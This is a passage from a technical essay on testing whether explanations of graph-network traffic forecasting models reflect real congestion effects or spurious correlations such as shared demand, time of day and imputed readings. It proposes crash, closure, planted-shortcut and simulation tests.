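Busier detectors had higher gates in all eight cases. For comparison, the gate's correlation with distance from central London stayed between −0.19 and 0.19. This rules out one simple geographical pattern, but a detector's average flow over the year or its number of neighbours would have been a stronger alternative explanation to test than distance.

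The gate also differed between the two days, mainly in the forecasts for 09:44 and 21:44. The window for 21:44 starts at 15:44, so it includes the evening peak. On Monday, the gate in that window was highest at 18:44. In Monday's window for 09:44, it rose from 0.349 in the early morning to 0.456 at 09:14, while on Sunday it was nearly flat. Li, Chen and Jin conclude that the gate follows the daily and weekly cycle of travel, which fits the idea that busy places depend more on their neighbours.

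These differences are small, at most about 4% of the gate's value. The largest has a narrow 95% interval (0.0134 to 0.0151), but that interval reflects variation between detectors on one Monday and one Sunday and does not measure how much the difference varies from week to week.

### Other explanations for the pattern

The model computes the gate from a state that already contains the detector's recent flow. Li, Chen and Jin acknowledge that a gate responding only to that flow would produce the same correlation. They claim only that the gate rises with traffic load, not that reliance on neighbours causes this. Retraining the model with each detector connected to randomly chosen ones could test the cause. If the gate still rose with flow, the correlation would not be evidence that nearby traffic matters.

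Each correlation also compares different roads at one moment. Suppose that every morning road X carries 3,000 vehicles an hour and has a gate of 0.45, while road Y carries 500 and has a gate of 0.35. The gate then correlates perfectly with flow across the two roads, even though neither road's gate changes with its traffic from day to day. The model can learn permanent differences between roads because it receives each segment's location and length.

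The gate does not simply rise with traffic over time. Monday's mean gate was higher for 03:44 than for 15:44, although the 03:44 window runs through the night and the 15:44 window through the middle of the day. The correlation with flow was also weaker at 09:44 than at 03:44 on both days, possibly because most of the 09:44 window falls before the rush hour.

The values within the windows are even stranger. The encoder has no history to draw on at the first reading of a window. On Monday, the mean gate for that first reading was 0.428 at 03:44, 0.347 at 09:44 and 0.342 at 15:44, so it was highest when traffic was lightest. The gate was 0.456 at 09:14, as the last reading of one window, and 0.347 at 09:44, as the first of another. Traffic probably did not change enough in half an hour to explain the drop, so the gate must depend partly on how many readings the encoder has already processed.

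The same flow can also occur in both free-flowing traffic and a queue, so heavy flow doesn't necessarily mean congestion. The average speed in the English data was 60.6 mph, so most of the readings probably describe free-flowing traffic. Li, Chen and Jin had speeds as well as flows, so they could have checked whether the gate was higher at slow detectors than at fast ones with the same flow. The model also has separate gates for the neighbours at each end of a segment. In congestion, the gate for the downstream end should rise relative to the other, but the paper reports only combined values.

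Finally, a large gate need not have a large effect. The update can be rewritten as

$$\bar{h} = h + \rho\,(\tilde{h} - h),$$

which shows that the effect also depends on how different the neighbours are. If one of the 32 numbers is 0.5 for the detector and 0.6 for its neighbours, a gate of 0.45 changes it by 0.045. If the neighbours' value is 0.9, a gate of only 0.35 changes it by 0.14. Multiplying the gate by the size of this difference would give a better measure of influence.

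Li, Chen and Jin cite earlier work that agrees with theirs. In *Explainability techniques applied to road traffic forecasting using Graph Neural Network models* (2023), García-Sigüenza, Llorens-Largo and colleagues applied several explanation methods to a graph network that learns its own links. GraphMask had the highest fidelity and let them discard up to 95% of the detectors. According to Li, Chen and Jin, they also found that the model used simpler information at low flows and richer information as flow rose. That is plausible, but the model could do this without recognising congestion. At night almost every road is clear, so a detector's own readings and the time of day are usually enough for a good forecast.

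### Removing the graph layers

In their second test, Li, Chen and Jin removed one or both graph layers and retrained the model from scratch. The table gives the mean absolute error for flow, in vehicles per hour, with 30-minute readings. The "clipped" gate is a variant that can reach exactly 0 or 1. The last column gives errors on a separate validation period, which they recorded while training with the ordinary gate.

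| Model | Test error | Test error, clipped gate | Lowest validation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both graph layers | 124.3 | 116.0 | 119.7 |
| Encoder layer removed | 118.3 | 119.9 | 121.8 |
| Decoder layer removed | 117.8 | 120.5 | 123.2 |
| No graph layers | 127.8 | 127.8 | 125.8 |

From the first column, they conclude that the two layers are largely redundant. Removing either one did no harm, and removing both did.

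The other two columns make this less certain, because the model with both layers is the best in both. Li, Chen and Jin trained each model once, from a random starting point, and stopped after about 767 updates while the errors were still fluctuating. Their standard deviation over the last five validation checks was between 4.0 and 8.5 vehicles per hour. Li, Chen and Jin therefore do not interpret differences smaller than about 4, including the 0.55 between the two models with one layer removed. The gains of 6.0 and 6.6 from removing a layer are only slightly above that threshold.

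The model with no graph layers is the worst in every column, which is better evidence that exchanging information helps. With hourly readings, however, it had a lower error than the model with both, 137.4 compared with 141.7.

### Closing a gate is not removing a layer

Li, Chen and Jin also tried to withdraw the neighbours' information gradually, by adding a penalty to the training loss:

$$\text{loss} = \text{forecast error} + \lambda \times \text{mean gate}.$$

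A larger $\lambda$ pushes the gates towards zero. At $\lambda = 0.1$, the encoder gate averaged 0.004 and the decoder gate 0.089. The error was 118.1, almost the same as after removing the encoder layer. At $\lambda = 1$, both gates were below 0.01 and the error was 118.3. But removing both layers gave an error of 127.8, 9.5 higher.

They attribute the gap to early training, when the gates are still open and detectors exchange information. This exchange shapes the weights in the rest of the model, and those weights remain after the gates close. A model trained without graph layers never goes through that stage.

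If this is right, it weakens the case that forecasts need the neighbours. With both gates below 0.01, more than 99% of each state comes from the detector itself, so the model does almost the same calculation as one with no graph layers. If it can still reach an error of 118.3, the higher error after removal may mean only that the smaller model is harder to train in 767 updates. Stronger penalties gave errors of 119.4 at $\lambda = 10$, 129.4 at 100 and 145.5 at 10,000. These models should hardly use the graph, yet their errors differ by up to 26 vehicles per hour, so training must have a large effect.

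Later layers might also amplify the small amount of neighbour information that still gets through. Setting the gates to exactly zero in the trained model and running it again would show whether they do. Li, Chen and Jin measured the gates at these penalty strengths on only one Sunday, so the gates may be more open on weekdays.

The order in which the gates closed does not show which layer matters more. The model evaluates the encoder gate at twelve readings and the decoder gate once, so twelve of every thirteen penalised values belong to the encoder. Closing the encoder gate, which closed first, was therefore the easiest way to reduce the penalty. Li, Chen and Jin conclude that an internal measure provides a hypothesis about which parts a model needs, and that only removing parts and retraining the model can test it.

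In *Do We Really Need Adaptive Global Spatial Attention for Traffic Forecasting?*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a mismatch in the other direction, using five training runs for each model. Making all the attention weights between places equal in trained models raised the error by 20% on PEMS04, 44% on PEMS03 and 139% on New York taxi data. Models trained with equal weights from the start had errors within 1.3% of those with ordinary attention. The models trained with ordinary attention relied heavily on their attention weights, but retraining alone would not have shown this, because the models with equal weights forecast about as accurately.

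Zhang and colleagues also compared how much other detectors and the time inputs contribute to a model's accuracy. On four Californian flow datasets, retraining the model without the part that mixes information between detectors raised the error by 0.4% to 2.8%. Removing the time inputs (time of day and, on three of the datasets, day of the week) raised it by 4% to 15%. An explanation that changes at rush hour could therefore come from a model that relies mostly on the time of day.

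### What a memorised timetable can do

A model can forecast traffic very well by memorising what is usual for each place, hour and day. Zheng, Bagloee and Sarvi (2025), in *A comparative study of deep learning and ensemble learning*, gave XGBoost only calendar information, such as the hour, the day of the week and whether the day was a public holiday. It had the best average accuracy for hourly flows up to 30 days ahead on both Melbourne's signalled roads and California's freeways.

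A predictor can have good average accuracy for the next hour even if it only repeats a timetable of usual traffic. Kitahara, Shirakami and colleagues (2026), in *CASTANET*, forecast queue lengths on 2,032 road segments in Tokyo. A simple historical average had a root mean squared error of 47.8 metres, compared with 43.6 to 46.3 for seven neural networks. The difference was much clearer on the rare occasions when traffic departed from its usual pattern. Among the longest tenth of queues after accidents, the historical average had an error of 417 metres, compared with 288 to 367 for the networks.

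The English model receives the time of day, the day of the week and public holidays as inputs, so it could learn to open its gates on busy roads and on Monday mornings without responding to that day's traffic. A stricter test has to hold the time of day fixed and change something else.

| Comparison at the same clock time | A model that has memorised the timetable | A model that responds to traffic |
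|---|---|---|
| Congested and clear weekdays | Gives nearly the same forecast, with the same explanation | Depends more on downstream detectors on congested days |
| A quiet day that the calendar inputs do not mark | Forecasts the usual rush hour | Forecasts light traffic once the readings are low |
| A crash downstream | Forecasts the usual speed, with no more credit for detectors in the queue | Forecasts a slowdown as the queue approaches, with more credit for those detectors |
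| The clock input moved by two hours | Forecasts the usual traffic for the new time | Changes its forecast only slightly |

### Running the comparisons

**Ordinary weekdays.** For each detector $i$ and clock time $c$, the auditor subtracts the usual values from the explanation and from the measured speed:

$$\Delta e_{i,t} = e_{i,t} - \bar{e}_{i,c}, \qquad \Delta v_{i,t} = v_{i,t} - \bar{v}_{i,c}.$$

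Here $e$ could be the gate or the share of attribution on downstream detectors. If the explanation follows congestion, the downstream share should be above its usual value when speed is below its usual value. Roads X and Y would now show no relationship, because their gates never change. To see what chance would produce, the auditor should shuffle whole days, since detectors on the same day share weather and accidents.

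A public holiday is a poor test if the model's inputs identify it. Zheng and colleagues used Shapley values to explain XGBoost's forecasts for 8:00 on 26 and 27 December in Melbourne. On the 26th, the holiday input greatly reduced the forecast. The 27th was not a public holiday, but the model had learned that traffic is light in the last days of the year, so the day-of-year input reduced that forecast. Both forecasts were accurate, and neither used any traffic readings. An unplanned quiet day, such as one with heavy snow, would be a better test.

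Holidays can still show how much a model relies on the calendar and how much on the readings. Suppose it forecasts 1,800 vehicles an hour for an ordinary Thursday at 8:00 and 700 for a holiday. With the holiday's readings and the ordinary calendar, it forecasts 900. With ordinary readings and the holiday calendar, it forecasts 1,700. Changing the readings lowers the forecast by 900 or 1,000, depending on which calendar the model is given, and changing the calendar lowers it by 100 or 200, depending on the readings. The averages, 950 for the readings and 150 for the calendar, are the Shapley values of the two groups of inputs, and they add up to the full drop of 1,100. For a model that used only the calendar, the readings would have a Shapley value of zero.

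A crash is a better test than the rush hour because it changes the readings in one part of the network and leaves the rest as usual. In *Proxy Reconstruction Pre-training for Ramp Flow Prediction at Highway Interchanges* (2025), a version of the model that learned only from patterns over time predicted when the peaks would come, but during local congestion it sometimes misjudged how much traffic would leave at an exit.

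Accidents are not random, so congestion that follows a crash might have formed anyway. Kitahara and colleagues trained a network to identify current accidents from earlier traffic and accident records, and it scored 0.84 on a scale where chance is 0.5. The auditor should therefore compare each crash day with ordinary days when the same road had similar speeds just before the time of the crash. Kitahara and colleagues also show an accident with no clear effect on traffic, so choosing cases by a measured slowdown near the crash is better than relying on the accident record alone.

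Finding enough cases may be difficult, because accidents occurred in only 0.01% of the Tokyo samples and, as *Towards Resilient Transportation* (2025) notes, most traffic datasets lack detailed incident information. If there are enough, the auditor should keep some crash locations out of training, because a model could also memorise what usually happens after a crash at a known black spot. *A Graph Neural Network Surrogate Model for Incident-Based Travel Time Prediction* (2026) did this in simulation with 30 locations.

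Retraining the model without the clock input does not stop it from predicting by time of day, because it can infer the time from traffic readings. Six hours of readings that start low and rise steeply are enough to identify a weekday morning, and even readings from a detector on the far side of the city can indicate the time. Shifting the clock input in the trained model is more informative, though a large shift creates a combination of time and traffic that the model has never been trained on. The auditor should start with a shift of 30 minutes and also try the label of another weekday. A model that infers the time from its readings will pass this test, so the incident comparison is still necessary.

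Some reliance on the timetable is reasonable, because no reading can reveal a crash an hour before it happens, and the usual traffic is then the best available forecast. Zheng and colleagues found that neural networks forecast holiday traffic much more easily one hour ahead than 30 days ahead, because at one hour the networks could adapt to recent readings. The auditor should therefore run the crash comparison only on forecasts made after the slowdown has reached at least one detector, and at a horizon short enough for the queue to affect the traffic being forecast.

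Anyone could run the weekday, holiday and clock comparisons on the English study without training a new model, because Li, Chen and Jin have published the processed data and the trained weights. The test period contains 50 ordinary weekdays and two public holidays. The crash comparison would need accident records and, for most queues, readings taken more often than every half hour.

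## Finding spurious correlations that a faithful explanation reports

Testing a model on crash days and unmarked quiet days can show that it responds to the day's traffic instead of a memorised timetable, but it may still be responding to the wrong road. A faithful explanation will then give that road a large share of the credit, and the faithfulness checks won't flag this because the model does use that road.

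### Two roads with the same rush hour

Suppose roads A and B are on opposite sides of a city and no traffic passes between them. Let $a$ and $b$ be their latest flow readings, in hundreds of vehicles an hour above or below average. Both follow the city's demand for travel, $D$, which has a variance of 9. Each reading adds its own noise, with a variance of 1:

$$a = D + e_a, \qquad b = D + e_b, \qquad b_{\text{next}} = D + e_{\text{next}}.$$

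A model forecasts $b_{\text{next}}$ from $a$ and $b$. Each reading has a variance of 10, and any two have a covariance of 9, so the weights that minimise the mean squared error satisfy

$$10w_a + 9w_b = 9, \qquad 9w_a + 10w_b = 9.$$

Road A gets the same weight as road B itself, 9/19 or about 0.47, because the two readings measure demand equally well and averaging them cancels some of the noise.

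The mean squared error is 1.47. Without road A, the best forecast is $0.9b$ and the error rises to 1.90. If the auditor sets $a$ to its average without retraining the model, the error rises to 3.72. When both roads' readings are 3 above average, the forecast is 2.84 above average, and Shapley values with average traffic as the reference attribute half of that increase to each road. The explanation is correct, and ablation confirms that road A is important.

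When a crash on road A cuts its reading by 6, or 600 vehicles an hour, the forecast for B drops by 2.84, although nothing has happened on B. The mean squared error in these cases is 9.55, compared with 1.90 for a model that ignores A. Even so, the model that uses A has the lower average error unless such crashes affect more than about 5% of readings. In the Tokyo data, accidents occurred in 0.01% of samples, so choosing a model by average accuracy would mean choosing the one with the spurious link.

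More roads make this worse. If 20 other roads share B's demand but don't influence B, the best linear forecast weights all 21 readings equally, and its error falls to 1.05. A faithful explanation would then give about 95% of the credit to roads that have no effect on B.

### Sources of spurious links

Shared demand is only one of the ways in which traffic data can produce such links.

| Source | What a faithful explanation shows | Quick check |
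|---|---|---|
| Shared demand | Steady credit for distant roads, much the same whichever sensor the model is forecasting | Compare explanations for several sensors |
| Weather | More credit for distant roads on wet days, perhaps with delays that follow the storm | Separate wet days from dry ones |
| Clock input | Large credit for the time of day. If the explanation covers only traffic readings, the rush hour is already in the forecast at the reference input. | Shift the clock input |
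| Sensor identity embedding (numbers the model learns for each sensor) | Different forecasts for two sensors with identical readings | Swap the two sensors' embeddings |
| Missing readings stored as zeros | Sudden large credit for readings of exactly zero, often at several sensors at once | Replace the zeros with averages |
| Imputed readings | Credit for whichever sensors or times supplied the filled-in values | Repeat on periods with complete data |

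**Shared demand.** *PRELUDE* (2026) describes the same problem in trained forecasting models and calls it spurious dependency. Using other variables reduced the models' errors substantially, but the models used them in nearly the same way for every target, and the gain came from components common to all the variables. The weights for the 21 roads show the same pattern, since they don't change with the road being forecast. A congestion wave would produce weights that differ between targets, because each sensor has its own downstream neighbours.

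**Weather.** Rain can slow every road in a city within the same hour. If a storm crosses the city from west to east, the western roads slow first, and their readings help predict readings from eastern roads, with a delay that grows with distance. This could look like a congestion wave if the storm moved upstream at a similar speed. *WED-Net* (2026) warns that models trained mostly on ordinary weather learn patterns that fail in heavy rain, when people work from home or travel at other times.

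Correlations between a model's errors at different sensors can hint at such common causes. *Error Adjustment Based on Spatiotemporal Correlation Fusion for Traffic Forecasting* (2025) found these correlations in one graph network's errors on PeMS data, and lists weather, signal timing and changes in demand among the factors behind them. Correlated errors may also come from a real queue that the model failed to predict, so they do not prove a common cause.

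Time of day and sensor identity are hard to separate from the links between sensors. In *Because Every Sensor Is Unique, so Is Every Pair*, Prabowo, Shao and colleagues (2023) built G-SWaN, a model that adds the encoded time of day to the encoded traffic readings before any information passes between sensors. The information passed from sensor A to sensor B therefore includes the time of day, and a method that scores links would attribute the effect of time of day to the link.

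G-SWaN also learns an embedding for each sensor. On PEMS-BAY, Prabowo and colleagues tried to use these embeddings to recover the sensors' coordinates, which the model had never received. A linear regression explained 40% of the variation. Adding sines, cosines and tangents of the embedding values raised this to 99.6%, but extra inputs raise the figure even when they are random, and the researchers report no score for sensors left out of the fit. The linear result still suggests that the embeddings contain some information about location. A model that can tell sensors apart and receives the time as an input can learn a separate daily traffic pattern for each location.

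In METR-LA, the average speed is 53.7 mph and the standard deviation is 20.3 mph. After the usual rescaling, a missing reading stored as zero is 2.65 standard deviations below average, so the model gets the same input as it would for stopped traffic. If a communications fault stops a dozen detectors from reporting at the same time, their zeros will be strongly correlated. Leaving missing values out of the error calculation does not remove them from the inputs. G-SWaN replaces missing inputs with the average of the training data.

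Imputation, or filling gaps in the data, can leak future readings into a model's inputs. Suppose a detector reads 60 mph at 7:55, fails, and reads 30 mph at 8:25. Straight-line interpolation fills the gap with 55, 50, 45, 40 and 35. A model that receives the first two of these can work out the 8:25 reading at 8:05. The explanation would attribute the prediction to the detector's own recent readings, which is physically plausible, so only a comparison with complete data would expose the leak.

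### What learned graphs contain

Researchers often let a model learn its own links and describe the result as a discovery about traffic. This practice owes much to *Graph WaveNet for Deep Spatial-Temporal Graph Modeling*, in which Wu, Pan and colleagues (2019) gave each sensor two learned embeddings, one as a source and one as a target. Stacking these in matrices $E_1$ and $E_2$, they computed the links as

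$$A_{\text{learned}} = \text{softmax}\big(\text{ReLU}(E_1E_2^{\mathsf{T}})\big).$$

ReLU sets negative scores to zero, and softmax then exponentiates each score and divides it by the sum of the exponentials in its row. Wu and colleagues state that the model can capture "hidden spatial dependency" this way.

ReLU is meant to eliminate weak connections by setting their scores to zero, but the softmax that follows gives them some weight because the exponential of zero is one. Suppose a row for 207 sensors contains one score of 5 and 206 zeros. The strong link gets a weight of 0.42, and the other 206 share the remaining 0.58 equally. More than half of the row's weight therefore goes to a plain average of the other sensors, which is a good way to measure demand shared across the network.

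Wu and colleagues also noticed that a few sensors had large weights for most of the others. One of them, sensor 9, is near the intersection of several main roads, and they took this as confirmation that it influences much of the network. Shared demand would explain the large weights equally well, because a busy intersection is a good place to measure how many people are travelling.

The learned links reduced error almost as much as road links did, but added little when combined with them. Averaged over the hour on METR-LA, the mean absolute error was 3.58 mph with no links, 3.10 with learned links alone, 3.08 with road links in both directions, and 3.04 with both learned and road links.

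G-SWaN uses the same formula. On METR-LA, Prabowo and colleagues found that its learned matrix had a cosine similarity of 0.0226 to the road graph, where 1 means the same pattern of weights and 0 means no overlap. The road graph has 1,515 links among 42,849 possible entries, and two unrelated sets of that many equally weighted links would have a similarity of about 0.035. The learned links are therefore no closer to the road network than random ones. Prabowo and colleagues consider this intended, because the model receives the road graph separately and uses the learned matrix to add connections between distant sensors. That explains the low similarity, but it doesn't show that the added connections are real.

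Not every learned matrix looks like this. Part of the one that Alisetti and colleagues trained followed clusters in the road network. Such a match is some evidence in a model's favour, but neighbouring roads share demand and weather as well as queues.

### Random graphs and simple baselines

If the choice of links mattered much, a model given random links should predict badly. Cini, Zambon and Alippi (2023) tested this in *Sparse Graph Learning from Spatiotemporal Time Series*, using an attention model in which sensors could exchange information only along the links of a given graph. The random graph included each possible link with 10% probability, which gives a sensor in METR-LA about 21 neighbours. The table gives mean absolute errors in mph.

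| Links | METR-LA, 15 min | METR-LA, 30 min | METR-LA, 60 min | PEMS-BAY, 60 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.84 | 3.26 | 3.74 | 2.01 |
| Random | 2.80 | 3.16 | 3.52 | 1.90 |
| Road distance | 2.72 | 3.11 | 3.56 | 1.99 |
| Learned | 2.73 | 3.05 | 3.41 | 1.87 |

Cini and colleagues comment that the random graph was often competitive with more complex approaches. It beat the road graph on both datasets for forecasts an hour ahead. The forecast horizon probably explains this. A forecast 15 minutes ahead depends on the queue a few kilometres downstream, which the road graph includes. For a forecast an hour ahead, the relevant wave is about 20 km away, and a random sample of 21 sensors gives a good estimate of how busy the whole area is. A faithful explanation of the random-graph model would attribute its forecasts to sensors that were picked at random.

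The learned graph did better than the random one throughout, so the choice of links makes some difference. But when a model with a learned graph improves, the graph may not be the cause. *Bilevel Graph Structure Learning, Revisited* (Kim and Jang, 2026) examined methods that alternate between several updates to the model's weights and one update to the strengths of its links, and ran the same training schedule with the links frozen. On PEMS04, the error was 20.93 vehicles with ordinary training, 20.01 with the new schedule and frozen links, and 19.75 with learned links. The schedule alone therefore produced 78% of the gain on PEMS04, and it produced 101% on PEMS07 and 81% on PEMS08.

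On METR-LA, learning the links made the forecasts worse, with an error of 3.32 mph compared with 3.24. Kim and Jang suggest that the distance graph already matches the way waves spread in speed data, leaving little to gain. This is plausible, but they fitted the explanation to only six datasets. Their control also applies only to methods that adjust an existing graph in this way, so it doesn't cover Graph WaveNet.

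In *A Critical Audit of Spatiotemporal Forecasting Benchmark Datasets and Models* (August 2026), Martin, Heilig and colleagues examined how much graph networks add by comparing them with tuned linear models that forecast each sensor from its own last twelve readings. On PEMS04, the linear model's error was 27.8 vehicles and Graph WaveNet's was 18.8. Adding the time of day reduced the linear model's error to 22.0, closing almost two thirds of the gap. On METR-LA, adding the time of day closed about a third of the gap.

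The linear models narrowed the gap on traffic data, but Martin and colleagues report that the graph networks kept an advantage of 15% to 35%. They report the opposite result on weekly chickenpox cases, where a linear model with yearly seasonality beat the graph networks.

That advantage does not measure the value of links, because the graph networks are also nonlinear. Their comparison includes STID, a neural network that uses each sensor's identity, the time of day and the day of the week but passes no information between sensors. It had lower errors than DCRNN on five of the six traffic datasets, including 18.35 vehicles against 19.66 on PEMS04. DCRNN did better on METR-LA, at 3.03 mph against 3.12. Using the day of the week gives STID an advantage, but its results still show how accurate a model can be with sensor identity and time information instead of links.

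Martin and colleagues also measured how strongly each sensor's readings correlate with its neighbours' earlier readings after controlling for the sensor's own earlier reading. In the traffic data, this partial correlation was fairly small but lasted for many time steps. A congestion wave should produce a correlation mainly at one delay, so slow changes in shared demand seem a more likely cause. Even a large partial correlation would not prove influence, since it is 0.47 in the two-road example, where road A has no effect on road B.

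### When a distant link is worth keeping

People who build these models reasonably reply that roads can affect each other without being neighbours, as when drivers change route. *T-Graphormer* (2025) adds that two distant segments of one highway can behave alike because the same traffic dynamics influence both, while a residential street and the highway beside it can behave quite differently. A graph based on distance alone would miss the relationship between the distant segments and overstate the one between the street and the highway.

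Forecasters can also argue that it doesn't matter whether the link is causal, because using data from road A reduces the error for road B from 1.90 to 1.47 on every ordinary day. For a journey-time website, that reduction may be all that matters. The link becomes a problem when someone acts on it or when the two roads stop sharing demand, and a crash on A causes both. Planners could keep the benefit more safely by giving the model a direct estimate of city-wide demand, averaged over enough sensors that one crash hardly changes it.

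An auditor who finds a link between two distant roads, A and B, has to establish whether it reflects rerouting or shared demand. If A and B are alternative routes, blocking A should increase the flow on B. If the link comes from shared demand, the model has learned a positive weight, so it forecasts a decrease on B when A is blocked.

### Testing a suspicious link

**Hold the time of day fixed.** Subtracting each sensor's usual value for the hour removes the part of demand that repeats daily. If the shared demand that remains has a variance of $s$, and the noise still has a variance of 1, road A's weight in the best linear forecast is

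$$w_a = \frac{s}{2s+1}.$$

With $s = 9$, the weight is 0.47. If time of day explains eight ninths of the variation in demand, removing its effect lowers $s$ to 1, but the weight is still 0.33. The weight reaches zero only if the two roads have nothing in common except time of day, so a link that survives this test may still come from weather, a football match or a busy week.

An auditor can use crashes on A, the suspicious road that the explanation credits, to check whether traffic on B changes as the model predicts. The earlier crash comparison instead tested whether a model responds to a queue that will reach the place it is forecasting. If the link between A and B is real, the forecasts for B after crashes on A should be right on average. In the example, they would be 2.84 too low. The ordinary forecast error has a standard deviation of 1.21, so the average error over ten independent crashes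 would have a standard error of 0.38, and the bias would be obvious.

These natural experiments are imperfect because the same rain can cause a crash on A and slow traffic on B. The auditor should choose crashes that happened in dry weather and before which B was flowing normally, and check that no diversion leads from A to B.

An auditor can use planned closures, because roadworks are scheduled weeks ahead and the morning's traffic can't have caused them. Closures also make a much larger change. If A normally carries 1,500 vehicles an hour, closing it lowers the forecast for B by about 710 vehicles an hour. Night and weekend closures are less useful because there is little demand to share. The auditor must also check how the dataset records a closed road, since a true zero and a missing reading may look the same.

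An auditor can check for a spurious correlation by testing the model on a period when the suspected common cause is absent, such as school holidays for two roads that both carry school traffic. Suppose that a year later roads A and B serve separate demands, each still with a variance of 9. The old model's error on road B rises from 1.47 to 5.96, while the error of a model that ignores A stays at 1.90.

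*Causal Time Series Generation via Diffusion Models* (2025) compares the relationship between traffic and each weather variable across the training, validation and test periods, and treats large differences as a sign of possible spurious correlation. The relationship changed mildly for cloud cover and much more for hourly rainfall. Rain probably does affect traffic, so an unstable relationship may still be real but depend on the season or the number of wet hours in each period. The comparison can also miss spurious correlations that are stable, such as one between two roads that share a rush hour every year.

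No single result is conclusive. A bias after crashes on A is the most direct evidence of a spurious link, provided there are enough crashes. If there are too few, simulated traffic can supply more.

### Planting a shortcut

All these tests start with a correlation that someone already suspects. Researchers test whether an explanation method would reveal an unsuspected one by adding a shortcut to the data, training a model on that data, and checking whether the explanation shows the shortcut.

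*Right on Time* (2024) describes two ways to add a spurious correlation to forecasting data. One copies values from the forecast period back into the inputs, which gives the model the answer. The other adds spikes at regular intervals throughout the series. The paper notes that such irregularities can also arise by accident when transmission faults lose or duplicate data packets.

For a traffic predictor, the auditor could choose detector C on another freeway and replace C's latest reading in half of the training windows with B's speed 15 minutes later, plus a little noise. The test then has three steps.

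1. Confirm that the model uses the shortcut. Change the planted value in test windows and check that the forecast for B follows it.
2. Compute explanations for those windows. They should give C's latest reading most of the credit.
3. Give the same altered windows to a model trained on clean data. Its explanations should give C very little credit.

The last step matters because a method that credits any unusual reading would pass the second step. A planted copy of future traffic is also much easier to find than a correlation caused by shared demand, so the auditor should repeat the test with weaker shortcuts, such as a small common signal added to two distant detectors.

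### Can explanations reveal a shortcut nobody suspects?

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) ran planted-shortcut tests on images and reached the conclusion stated in the title. They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, and added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the images of one class. They counted a model as relying on the added signal if adding it to other images switched more than 85% of predictions to that class, and as normal if it switched fewer than 10%.

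Attribution methods usually highlighted the tag when the researchers knew about it and examined images that contained it, but the methods also highlighted it for models that did not use it. On the dog photographs, the researchers scored how closely each explanation matched one that marked only the tag, with 1 meaning identical. Integrated Gradients scored 0.79 for the model that relied on the tag and 0.77 for the normal model. All the methods performed poorly on the blurred background.

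To imitate an auditor who doesn't know about the tag, they compared the two models' explanations on images without it. For Integrated Gradients, the similarity was only 0.35 to 0.39, which is weak by their own rule of thumb. So the explanations differed, but an auditor normally has no clean model to compare against, and a difference on untagged images does not indicate a tag.

They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Participants who were not warned about possible spurious signals gave the faulty model a median of 3 with any of the three kinds of explanation, and 4 with no explanation. The explanations made people more doubtful, but not enough to reject the model. Among participants who were warned, only those who saw explanations from a concept-based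 method rejected it, with a median of 2. That method tests a model's sensitivity to a concept the user names in advance.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanation methods may detect unknown spurious correlations after all. It compares explanations from models with and without a spurious signal, and proposes a score that works for every type of explanation. This is evidence that the explanations contain usable information, but it doesn't show that a person looking at them would notice the spurious signal.

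Later work hasn't removed the difficulty. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) concludes that shortcuts, especially complex ones, remain hard to find with standard explanation tools, and that it is hard to decide which features are spurious without domain knowledge. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) tested an automated search that groups the explanations of many images into clusters, which a person can then inspect for odd strategies. The search worked poorly when the features were complex or when very few images lacked the shortcut. A traffic auditor would also have very few examples without the shortcut, because traffic on the two roads rises and falls together on nearly all days.

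Most of this evidence comes from images, and Adebayo and colleagues say it is unclear whether their findings apply to time series. *Gradient-based Model Shortcut Detection for Time Series Classification* (2025), which is closer to traffic, found that classifiers can learn shortcuts from single points in a series. Models that do this have distinctive input gradients, which the paper uses to compute a score for detecting them. A traffic sensor that always fails at the same minute could create this kind of shortcut, but shared demand is spread over the whole window and would probably not produce the same gradient pattern.

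Traffic auditors can use distance and wave speed to rule out many links in advance, whereas people who inspect X-rays have no general rule for which pixels could not matter. An auditor can list every attribution that would need an impossible speed, then test those links against crashes and closures. This would find detector C on the other freeway, but it would miss an interpolated gap in B's own readings or two neighbouring roads that fill up together, because those links look physically reasonable. For these, the auditor has to check the data itself, starting with how its compilers recorded missing values and filled the gaps.

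## Testing on simulated traffic where the causes are known

Road detectors record what traffic did, but not what it would have done under different conditions. Suppose speed at detector A falls to 35 mph after a queue forms at detector B. To measure how much of the fall the queue caused, an auditor would need to see the same morning without the queue. Crashes and closures allow a rough comparison, but weather and demand also vary from day to day. In a simulator, the auditor can run the same morning twice and change only one thing.

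### Running the same morning twice

The simulator can be simple or detailed. The cell transmission model, which Carlos Daganzo published in 1994, divides a road into short cells and moves traffic between them according to the fundamental diagram. SUMO, an open-source simulator, moves individual vehicles according to rules for following the car ahead and changing lanes, as *Traffic Modeling with SUMO* (2023) explains. The test procedure is the same for both.

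1. **Simulate a corridor** many times, with varied demand and random slowdowns, and record five-minute speeds at a set of detectors.
2. **Rerun it with one local change**, such as a blocked lane, keeping the demand and the random seed the same. *Cooperative Evaluation of the Cause of Urban Traffic Congestion via Connected Vehicles* (2019) created incidents in SUMO by stopping some vehicles on a lane for a set time.
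3. **Subtract** one run from the other. The difference is the true influence of the change.
4. **Train a predictor** on the unaltered runs, keeping some whole runs for testing.
5. **Explain its forecasts** for the test runs and score the explanations against the true influences.

One rerun shows what a single change does everywhere, whereas an explanation lists everything that contributed to a single forecast. To build a map that matches an explanation, the auditor disturbs traffic at detector $j$ for one interval, at a delay $\tau$ before the moment being forecast, and records the change in speed at the forecast detector:

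$$T_{j,\tau} = |v_{\text{altered}} - v_{\text{unaltered}}|.$$

With ten detectors and twelve readings from each, this takes 120 reruns per forecast. In SUMO, a small change can also affect the random behaviour of other drivers. The auditor should average over several random seeds and ignore any effect no larger than that of a trivial change, such as delaying one car by a second.

*Back to the Future* (Khajeh-Hosseini and Talebpour, 2019) is a useful example of the first step, although Khajeh-Hosseini and Talebpour did not score explanations. They ran more than 2,000 simulations of a three-lane road about 12 km long and trained a network to predict how congestion waves would move over the next 20 seconds. In each run, they made random vehicles brake briefly (for example, for 15 seconds) or drive slowly for longer (for example, for 5 minutes). These disturbances could begin only during the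 20-second periods used as inputs, because no model can predict a random event before it starts.

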